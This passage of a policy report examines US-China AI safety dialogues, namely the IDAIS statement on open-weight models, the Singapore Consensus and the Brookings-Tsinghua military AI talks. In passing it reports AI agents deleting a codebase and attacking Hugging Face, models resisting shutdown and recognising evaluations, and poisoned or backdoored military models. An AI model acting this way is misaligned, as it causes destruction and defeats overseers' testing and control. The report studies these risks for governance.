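Many of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the model.

| Measure | Closed model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and delay | The developer can add restrictions later if the tests missed something | Too late, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Identity checks and monitoring | The developer can detect misuse and block an account | No effect on people who run their own copy |
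| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Users sometimes find ways around the refusals | Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing |
| Filtering dangerous data before training | The model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal | The same holds for every copy, unless someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Screening of DNA orders | Works at the supplier, whatever model the customer used | Works in the same way |

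The statement therefore treats delay as especially important for open-weight models, whose release it calls "irreversible". For biology, it adds filtering the training data to remove material such as papers on making a virus spread more easily. Filtering is meant to keep a model from acquiring knowledge that it would still have if it were only trained to refuse.

The scientists did not consider filtering a lasting solution. Someone with the missing papers could use them to train the model further, so the statement also asks governments to protect the most dangerous pathogen datasets. It does not propose similar filtering to prevent cyberattacks, probably because hacking uses the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful.

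These passages matter most for China because, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Delayed release and data filtering would fall mainly on Chinese companies, and identity checks and monitoring mainly on American ones, which keep their best models closed. The Chinese signatories therefore endorsed restrictions on open-weight models, an area where their country is strong.

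Beijing has reasons to be cautious about such restrictions. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. Graham Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press in August 2026, inferred that Chinese officials had not considered the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The argument for a shared threat is weak here, because if a criminal uses a Chinese model against a foreign hospital, the hospital suffers the damage while China keeps the benefits of wide adoption.

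The statement's rules might have changed how Moonshot released Kimi K3. The company made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of the model by British and American government evaluators. According to The Decoder, they found that the model could attack small company networks with weak defences on its own, once someone had told it to and had given it a way in. Moonshot still published the weights. There was no agreed threshold for deciding whether this level of ability called for a delay.

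Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Hedlin listed GLM-5.3 among open-weight models on 24 September, about six weeks after the Axios article, so the delay was probably short.

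In October Moonshot tried a different approach. It said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the Kimi model matched a leading American model released in June. The curbs may have prevented an even stronger result, but anyone could still download a very capable hacking model.

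Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping investigate. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. The London proposal to give defenders early access would address part of this problem if developers approved the right people before an attack.

### Testing the one-year forecast

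The statement's most testable claim is that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. That year ends on 19 April 2027 if counted from the end of the meeting. The signatories also thought some damage was likely, or hard to avoid in the stronger wording of the Chinese version.

It is not clear who has to gain these capabilities. The Chinese text refers to actors with extremely limited resources, but Tsinghua's English news report uses the phrase "minimal technical capacity". A skilled hacker with no money would fit only the first description. The statement also doesn't define a state-level capability or specify how many such capabilities would be enough.

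Strong evidence shows that AI systems have become much better at hacking. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen in the ability to carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the task length leading models could manage with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been every eight months. At the faster rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the slower rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that newer models had exceeded the earlier projections.

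Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so unskilled attackers did not gain this ability from it. Open-weight models bring the forecast closer to coming true. AISI estimated in July that they trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. With a gap of that size, restricting a closed model gives defenders about half a year before open-weight models offer similar abilities without the developer's controls.

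In July, Chinese models still clearly trailed the leading American ones in cyberattack tests. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given the model a way in. On a harder set of 41 tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a single full exploit, while leading American models achieved 20, according to The Decoder.

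By December, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

If the forecast requires only that people can obtain such a system, it may already have come true, at least four months early. The main doubt is whether the ability AISI measured counts as state-level, because AISI tested it on a simulated network rather than a live target defended by people. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The model is far too large for an ordinary computer, at about three trillion parameters according to Moonshot, but an attacker could rent the hardware.

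There is much weaker evidence that novices have used these abilities to cause serious damage. Criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their attacks, according to a summary of expert findings by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But doing familiar work faster with AI does not necessarily give them the capabilities of a state. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to remain concentrated among capable states, even as attacks become technically easier for criminals and activists.

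The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can threaten real organisations as well as simulated ones. Axios calls it a breach, while The Decoder says Hugging Face fended it off. The models belonged to OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced developers, so the incident provides little evidence of what a poor or unskilled attacker can do.

Flaws in widely used software matter more to such an attacker. Axios's article on GLM-5.3 reports vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, and in VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai presented the model's release as a benefit to defenders, who can repair such flaws if they learn of them first. That possibility counts in favour of early access. The article is not evidence that unskilled attackers could exploit the flaws on a large scale.

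Governments and companies have repeated the scientists' warning. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the timeline was months, not years, according to Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The agencies may have classified evidence, but some of the companies sell cyber defences. Their agreement makes the forecast more credible but does not show that it has come true.

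### What novices can do in a laboratory

The signatories wrote that AI "may" bring dangerous biological capabilities within reach "in the near future", possibly including the design of pathogens worse than any in nature. They set no deadline for this forecast, so nobody can say when it has failed.

Their evidence on AI's biological knowledge is better. They wrote that two years earlier, frontier systems had done much worse than experts with doctorates, but that the systems now beat them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. AISI lists the same three abilities in nearly the same words in its report on AI trends. The statement is probably repeating AISI's finding, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

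*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The result weakens the claim that lower-level biological capabilities are already within reach of non-experts, because better answers from a model did not reliably lead to better laboratory work.

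The trial does not contradict everything in the statement, which says only that models available by mid-2025 could help non-experts with "some steps" of laboratory work. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit. The models used in the trial were several months old when the scientists met in London and more than a year old by December 2026. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than another test of written answers.

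Researchers cannot safely or legally test the whole path to a biological weapon. ASIS International notes that studies of AI assistance could breach national security laws or weapons treaties, and that much of the relevant data is classified. According to the James Martin Center, several developers have added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models would provide such help.

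The trial also provides little evidence about experts, whom the London signatories wanted evaluators to test as well. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that the novices lacked and might gain more from help with design. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published an expert statement warning that AI-enabled tools could help a sophisticated attacker design a new pathogen and evade DNA screening. Screening based only on lists of known organisms would therefore be a weak defence against the people most able to use AI in a laboratory.

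## Shared research priorities: the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus lists research that would make AI safer. It is less demanding than the IDAIS statements, in which scientists ask governments to restrict AI. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries drew up the Consensus at a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025, and revised it after another conference in May 2026.

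Singapore's government convened the process, and staff of its Infocomm Media Development Authority helped write both editions. Officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union contributed alongside academics and company researchers, which puts the meetings closest to Track 1.5. But all the contributors spoke as individuals. The report lists their names, and they did not sign it as the IDAIS scientists sign their statements. Neither edition lists anyone from the US federal government.

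Singapore had its own reasons to host. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the authority wrote that they wanted a common research agenda because AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to evaluate and govern it. They also wanted Southeast Asia's needs represented, and they said people would adopt AI only if it was trustworthy. That argument suits a small trading country, and it lets governments support safety research without admitting that they might have to slow down their companies.

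### The first conference

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. An eight-member committee, which included Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell, prepared a draft. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned assessment of the evidence, and on research agendas from organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft over several rounds.

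This method makes agreement easier to reach. If someone objects that a draft neglects a problem, the writers can add the problem to the list.

The 2025 edition divides research into three areas. Take a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon:

- Assessing risk means finding out how much help the chatbot gives. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who use it with people who do not.
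- Building trustworthy systems means specifying what the chatbot should refuse to do, training it accordingly and verifying that the training worked.
- Controlling systems after deployment means watching for dangerous requests, stepping in when they occur and being able to shut the chatbot down.

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, not policy, so the participants did not have to agree on who may order a company to withdraw a chatbot or how much help with a weapon is too much.

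### Areas of mutual interest

The Consensus is based on the idea that competitors can gain by sharing some safety work. Song and colleagues call such work "areas of mutual interest" and compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information because any crash hurts both.

The idea comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which identifies four ways cooperation could backfire. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The paper's historical precedent is a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States was able to share basic designs for it with the Soviet Union in the early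 1960s because the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

Incident reporting is one example of how this reasoning applies to AI. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. If the agent's developer had reported the failure to a log shared by Chinese and American companies, describing the task, the agent's permissions and the safeguard that failed, a rival could have checked its own agents for the same fault. The report would not need to include the model's parameters or training methods, so it would do little to help the rival build a better model. The first developer would benefit when others reported their own failures.

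The case is harder if the agent was working for a power company, because a useful report might reveal a weakness in the electricity grid that a hostile reader could exploit before anyone fixed it. Bucknall and colleagues therefore want any reporting standard to specify which incidents it covers and who receives which details.

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols, such as reporting standards, than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Song and colleagues cite this work but include risk evaluations among the promising areas. They do acknowledge one difficulty, which is that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share. The Bucknall paper had no co-authors at Chinese institutions, so its ranking shows what Western researchers thought rivals could safely share.

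### The second edition

The second exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute published the new edition in July.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development and control | The same three, plus society's resilience when prevention fails |
| Loss of control | Stresses that experts disagree widely about its likelihood | Omits that passage and adds research on early signs, such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown |
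| Secure evaluation | Tests that protect the secrets of both developer and tester | The same aim, with a larger role for independent testers and a warning that practice lags behind what is possible |
| Agents | Short passages on verifying an agent's identity and on how agents interact | Separate sections on safer agents, groups of agents and shared infrastructure, plus a companion report |
| Open-weight models | Part of a section on robustness | A section of its own, which calls their risks an area of mutual interest |
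| Monitoring through computer chips | Chips could report on computing jobs or block them | Chips could show that a company or state is keeping an agreement |

The new passages on loss of control are more concrete. They cite experiments on separate abilities a system would need to escape human control, but state that current systems cannot cause a full loss of control. They also describe two ways people could lose control without a machine rebelling. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, some of which can already earn cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs. Institutions might also gradually hand over influence to AI until people could no longer take it back. The contributors still called assessing these risks "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

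The 2026 edition also covers a new problem inside AI laboratories. Developers now use AI to supervise other AI and to automate safety tests, so their own staff may not understand how the supervision works. The edition calls for ways to measure this automation and for secure systems that would tell outside authorities about powerful models that developers use internally.

Secure evaluation matters most for rivals. In the ideal arrangement, the tester cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests are run. A Chinese developer could then let a foreign institute test a model without handing it over, and the institute would not reveal its most sensitive questions about weapons. The engineering is unfinished, and nobody has settled how much access each kind of test requires. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes evaluation harder. Apollo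 Research found so much of this awareness in one of Anthropic's models that it concluded its results were not reliable evidence of the model's real behaviour.

The companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Some are familiar from computer security, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and keeping records that an auditor can check. Others concern whether people can understand an agent and interrupt it. For each principle, the report describes the rules in places including China, the United States, Singapore and the European Union, which makes it more useful to companies than a list of research questions.

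Several headings disappeared from the main report, including the science of measurement, precise editing of models, off-switches, containment and corrigibility, which means designing a system so that authorised people can change its goals or shut it down. The principle on interrupting agents partly overlaps with off-switches. The loss of corrigibility is harder to understand, because the same edition cites new evidence of models resisting shutdown. Research on preventing distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing one, also disappeared. Such research mainly protects the original model's owner from competitors, so it was never a natural shared interest.

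### Who took part from China

About 15 contributors to the 2025 edition came from Chinese institutions, about half of them from Tsinghua University. The others worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The list of contributors includes people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but no one from a Chinese AI company.

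In 2026 the number rose to about 22, including staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Two researchers came from the state think tank CAICT. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still missing, which weakens the section on open-weight models.

Chinese institutions also gained more say over the text. They supplied two of the eight planning committee members in 2025 and five of the 14 steering committee members in 2026. One of the three lead writers in 2026 worked for Concordia AI, which also helped run the secretariat. The second edition is therefore better evidence than the first of what Chinese specialists will endorse, though many of them belong to the group that signs the IDAIS statements.

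### A Chinese-hosted counterpart

Between the two Singapore meetings, a group convened in China went further into policy with the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who had both contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, led the work. China Daily (2025) reported that more than 20 experts had discussed a draft framework at a seminar that June.

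Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarises the result. The roughly 40 experts who contributed objected that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models. They wanted a system centred on the United Nations, with three main elements. States would agree on which risks threaten human survival and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Shared tests and testing platforms would support early warnings across borders. If a warning pointed to a catastrophe, emergency protocols would provide for suspending dangerous experiments and halting a model's deployment.

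These ideas resemble the emergency plans in the IDAIS statement from Venice, which Zeng signed, so the two texts are not independent. The new element was the host, since China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, organises the World Internet Conference. Concordia AI thought the report could shape the regulator's views, but also noticed that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

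An emergency protocol also requires a domestic authority with the power to stop a company. In an essay described in the same issue of the newsletter, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that China should give its cabinet explicit legal authority to suspend high-risk AI development. He acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether a comprehensive AI law was needed.

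### Are questions easier to agree on than limits?

The lists of names suggest that research priorities are easier to endorse than red lines. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Alibaba signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, but people from each company contributed to at least one edition of the Consensus. The comparison is imperfect because being listed as a contributor after a government conference commits a person to less than signing a warning does, though that difference also partly explains the pattern. A company can endorse research on dangerous capabilities without changing its release plans, whereas a red line might one day stop a release.

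Agreement on research questions can also hide disagreement about their importance. The 2026 edition reports a high level of agreement among its contributors but says that not all of them agreed on how to prioritise the research, which is a large exception in a document about priorities. For example, in November 2025 CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. Two of its researchers then contributed to the 2026 edition, which treats early signs of loss of control as a critical subject for research.

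The 2026 edition calls for agreed risk thresholds and "clear, operationalizable red lines", which nobody has set yet, and leaves researchers to work out what they should be. Better measurements would help, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The contributors also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, developers lacked a reason to use the methods, which more research will not provide.

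### Joint projects and money

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Consensus is coordination by that definition. Its contributors hoped it would inform research funding and encourage companies and countries to work together, but neither edition sets up a fund or a joint Chinese-American project. The clearest results are the second conference and the companion report on agents.

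Singapore has brought together participants from China, India, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia to test AI models for local languages and values, according to its officials. They present the exercise as part of Singapore's regional programme and do not credit it to the Consensus.

A future paper by Chinese and American scientists would not prove that the Consensus had an effect either. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, eight years before the first conference. A grant that cites the Consensus, or a shared incident log that companies in both countries use, would be stronger evidence.

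## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue: military AI, a common glossary and non-state actors

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and CISS deals mainly with military uses of AI, which the IDAIS statements and the Singapore Consensus largely leave aside. It grew out of a fear of an arms race. Chris Meserole, who helped start it while at Brookings, described its origins at the event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Around 2018, AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had made people worry about how fast AI was advancing, and Washington and Beijing had few ways of asking each other what they meant to do with it. Meserole and his colleagues also hoped that rules for AI would spread from these two countries to others, as they thought norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had done after beginning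 between the two Cold War superpowers.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Tsinghua University held a session on AI governance at a conference in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, and the first round took place that October. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and held a twelfth in Munich that February. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that CISS counted 14 rounds by June 2026.

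Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, led the American delegation at the time of the 2025 event. Other American participants include Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, and Meserole, who now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Chinese group that worked on the glossary included two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. CISS also does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries, according to *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (listed by CISS in English as *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*), a 2026 report by Lu, Xiao and colleagues.

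The Minderoo Foundation is one of the dialogue's two funders. Its founder, Andrew Forrest, has his own cause, which he sums up as "no harm to citizens" in war. Kahl thanked him at the 2025 event and said that Brookings was independent and that the speakers' views were their own.

According to Brookings' 2024 paper *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the delegations agree that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. They also agree that such weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control", and that humans must make, and answer for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed this nuclear principle in November 2024.

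Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. She said political tension and technological competition had limited its progress, especially on confidence-building measures, the practical steps rival armies take to make their behaviour easier for each other to understand.

### How a machine's mistake could start a crisis

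The principle on nuclear weapons covers only the final decision. Before a leader decides, satellites and radars have to detect an attack, computers have to combine the data, and officers have to present the options. AI could help with all of this, so a president who makes the final decision may still depend on information assembled by AI.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, he suggests that the two countries examine nuclear systems and conflict scenarios step by step to find where AI adds danger and both could accept a red line. He would also like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control.

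*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Melanie Sisson, one of the American delegates, gives the most systematic account of how military AI could go wrong. It divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, an AI system on a warship might mistake radar interference from a storm for an incoming missile. This technical failure is the initiation. The ship then fires at the supposed attacker, which is the action the other country sees, and the effect is a sunken patrol boat with its crew dead. The other government may respond by rescuing survivors, fighting back or retaliating elsewhere. If it retaliates with its own AI systems, those can fail too and start the four phases again.

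A crisis can also begin without a malfunction. Sisson lists government actions that disrupt or destroy something, whether deliberately, accidentally or because someone exceeded their orders. The affected government sees only what the machine did. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, it may become harder to tell a fault from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. Sun adds that some missiles, bombers and communication satellites serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so a country that detects one in use may not know whether it is in a nuclear or a conventional war. He thinks separating nuclear from conventional systems is often technically infeasible, and would focus on assessing intentions as events unfold.

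Someone could also cause the error deliberately, long before the crisis. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples a model learns from so that it later makes mistakes. An attacker could also plant a hidden trigger in the finished model. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese delegate, writes in the March 2026 report with his colleagues that a non-state group might do this to models inside nuclear command or other strike systems and then blackmail the government. He gives no example of a group that has come close, and these computers are among the best guarded in the world. The cause of a failure still matters, because a government that discovered a planted fault during a confrontation would probably suspect its rival first.

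The usual remedy is to keep a person in charge. Sun distinguishes three levels of human control: a person approves each action, a person watches the system and can step in, or the system works alone. He would require one of the first two for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would allow the third for some reconnaissance and supply systems. He also points out that in many systems nominally under human control, the human role has shrunk to formal approval, as when an officer has ten seconds and no independent data and can hardly refuse to press "confirm".

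### Where the two sides' proposals part

Sisson's essay opened an exchange among delegates, with replies by Kahl, Sun and Xiao. She asked which dangers to tackle first. Risk is normally calculated as the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered crisis. She suggested instead either counting the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system or starting with the systems closest to military use. Sun preferred the second approach but would also watch the other systems, because an immature technology may advance suddenly.

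Kahl explained why a treaty would be hard to verify. The same software can sit on civilian and military networks, and an inspector looking at a drone from outside cannot easily tell whether it uses AI. Enough access to find out might expose secrets or weaknesses. He therefore proposed measures that need little or no inspection:

- a shared classification of failures and incidents
- an exchange of testing principles and procedures, without the code
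- advance notice of exercises that involve drone swarms or other autonomous systems, and a report afterwards on safety lessons
- a way to check that a voice or text on a crisis line is real and not an AI forgery
- a person's authorisation before either side uses any weapon in routine encounters at sea or in the air
- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command.

Sun wanted some of the same things, including detailed logs of errors, but his political aims were larger. He proposed that the two countries and other technological powers ban certain military uses of AI outright and restrain their arms race, and binding agreements might eventually follow. He also suggested giving notice of deployments, whereas Kahl had suggested notice of exercises. Notice of deployments would reveal considerably more, because a rival would learn what is in service, while an army can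 choose what to show in an exercise.

Xiao began with politics, describing a security dilemma in which each state arms for its own safety, making the other feel less safe. She cited American export controls and talk of "winning the AI race" as causes of mistrust. In her view, rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward". R. David Edelman, an American delegate, takes nearly the opposite position. He told Brookings in July 2026 that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and compared it to talks between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War.

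If Xiao is right, Kahl's list has to wait until relations improve. The dialogue's history gives some support to both Edelman and Xiao. The delegates agreed on principles while relations were getting worse, as Edelman's view would predict. They made much less progress on confidence-building measures, which require an army to change what it does, and Xiao had blamed declining trust for the slow progress.

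The two Chinese authors, Sun and Xiao, also use "red line" differently. Sun means military uses that everyone should renounce, while Xiao means sensitive areas that each country should mark as closed to cooperation so that they can cooperate in others. An American who had read only one of them could agree to "discuss red lines" and prepare for the wrong topic.

### Thailand, May 2024

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a separate account of US-China talks on military AI, gives a better idea of how such an argument sounds in person. The meeting it describes took place at about the same time as the first official AI talks, in Geneva. The article's two American sources were Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who stayed anonymous.

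The article does not name the convener of the Thai meeting, and public sources do not conclusively identify it. It may not have been Brookings and CISS. They held two rounds between February 2024 and January 2025, so the date alone does not rule them out. But the Thai meeting belonged to a series that had taken up AI by about 2018, and the Brookings and CISS accounts of their own work do not mention that series' projects, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and a set of testing guidelines. If the series is separate, it may be the older of the two.

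The anonymous official said that Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles and that the Americans used role play to move them on to details. In one exercise, one imaginary country's weapon hit another's aircraft and killed the pilot. An algorithm had caused the strike, but the players realised that nobody would believe this when relations were tense. The explanation would be credible only if the country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

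For this reason the group turned to testing and to how countries should respond to accidents. Neither government would let the other investigate its armed forces, so the participants were drafting standards for investigations that each country would run itself. Under these standards, the country should find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers have fixed it. This is one of the more practical ideas from any of the dialogues because it requires no foreign inspectors, although a rival would still have to trust the result.

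The American side met Pentagon officials beforehand and hoped to finalise the proposed standards in Thailand. DefenseScoop did its interviews before the meeting and does not report whether the standards were finalised.

The talks were sometimes sour. The official recalled that in one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected, he asked whether that would mean "One dead American?" He may have been joking. The official called him "a Chinese official". If that was meant literally, the session was Track 1.5.

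Shanahan thought the two sides had for a while been talking past each other about autonomous weapons. They understood the difference only when both "put things down in print". Even a simple word caused trouble, because where the Americans said "system", the Chinese term might be translated as "platform".

### Two glossaries instead of one

The Brookings and CISS delegations had run into the same problem, so each side wrote its own glossary and compared it with the other's instead of negotiating shared definitions. Compromise wording might have hidden the disagreements that the delegates wanted to find.

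The two sides discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, using definitions that their governments' agencies had already published. The terms covered weapons systems, unmanned and autonomous weapons systems, lethality, the difference between autonomy and automation, and human-machine interaction. Both sides published longer lists that August. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they proposed 20 more terms about AI risk at the twelfth round, and that each side then defined nine of them. Brookings added those entries to its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in March 2025 and one more, apparently "loss of control", on 20 January 2026.

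The American definitions rely heavily on Pentagon documents. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) takes its definitions from military dictionaries, national standards and Chinese government papers. Neither list is official, and the Americans say that government policy would override their definitions. The third Chinese entry in the table comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

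| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossaries |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a person is able to override them | Divides them into acceptable and unacceptable. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without any human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns beyond what people can predict |
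| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful; designers have tested the weapon and operators have trained on it | Not an official military term. Humans confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
| Loss of control | People are unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | The system does not follow the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Also covers extremists using AI to acquire knowledge of weapons of mass destruction |

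A drone that chooses its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition if its operators can recall it. If China offered to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons", an American who had not read the glossary entry might mistake the offer for a sweeping concession, although the ban would leave nearly every weapon now under development untouched. The Chinese list of traits comes from a working paper the government submitted to UN talks in 2022, so the misunderstanding could easily arise between diplomats.

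Each side's definition of human control permits something the other's might prohibit. An officer who confirms a target on a screen without knowing how the computer found it meets the Chinese definition but fails the American requirement to be informed. A commander who knows the weapon and the area well, and sends it to find targets by itself, might meet the American definition without confirming any individual strike. The phrase the delegations agreed on, "appropriate human oversight or control", is broad enough to cover both cases, which probably made agreement easier and would make a breach hard to prove.

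The entries on loss of control could lead participants to discuss different problems. An American would expect to discuss a model that evades its developers, while a Chinese colleague might want to talk about terrorists using an AI system that does what they want. These problems need different remedies, since checking customers' identities does nothing about a deceptive model.

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition in Chinese and built one from the latest version of China's AI safety framework. He also borrowed two tests from international law on when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" if it ordered the particular act. Applied to AI agents, the first test would suit an operator who sets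 the plan, and the second would suit an operator who directs each action. This distinction can help in deciding who is responsible when an agent does something nobody asked for.

Some definitions would surprise people in the author's own country. The American glossary limits "catastrophic risk" to events that permanently harm at least a fifth of a country's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Under this definition, an attack that killed ten million Americans but did no other lasting harm would not count.

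A negotiator can use the glossaries to look up beforehand what the other side is likely to mean by a term. The glossaries do not settle any of these differences, and it is unclear whether officials use them.

### Are there enough technical experts?

Concordia AI complained in 2024 that foreign-policy and military people outnumbered technical ones in these dialogues, and the complaint applies to this one. Of the 14 people CISS names as members of its first glossary group, only Xie Haibin has a post in a department that works on intelligent technology. Most of the rest specialise in strategy, law or international relations.

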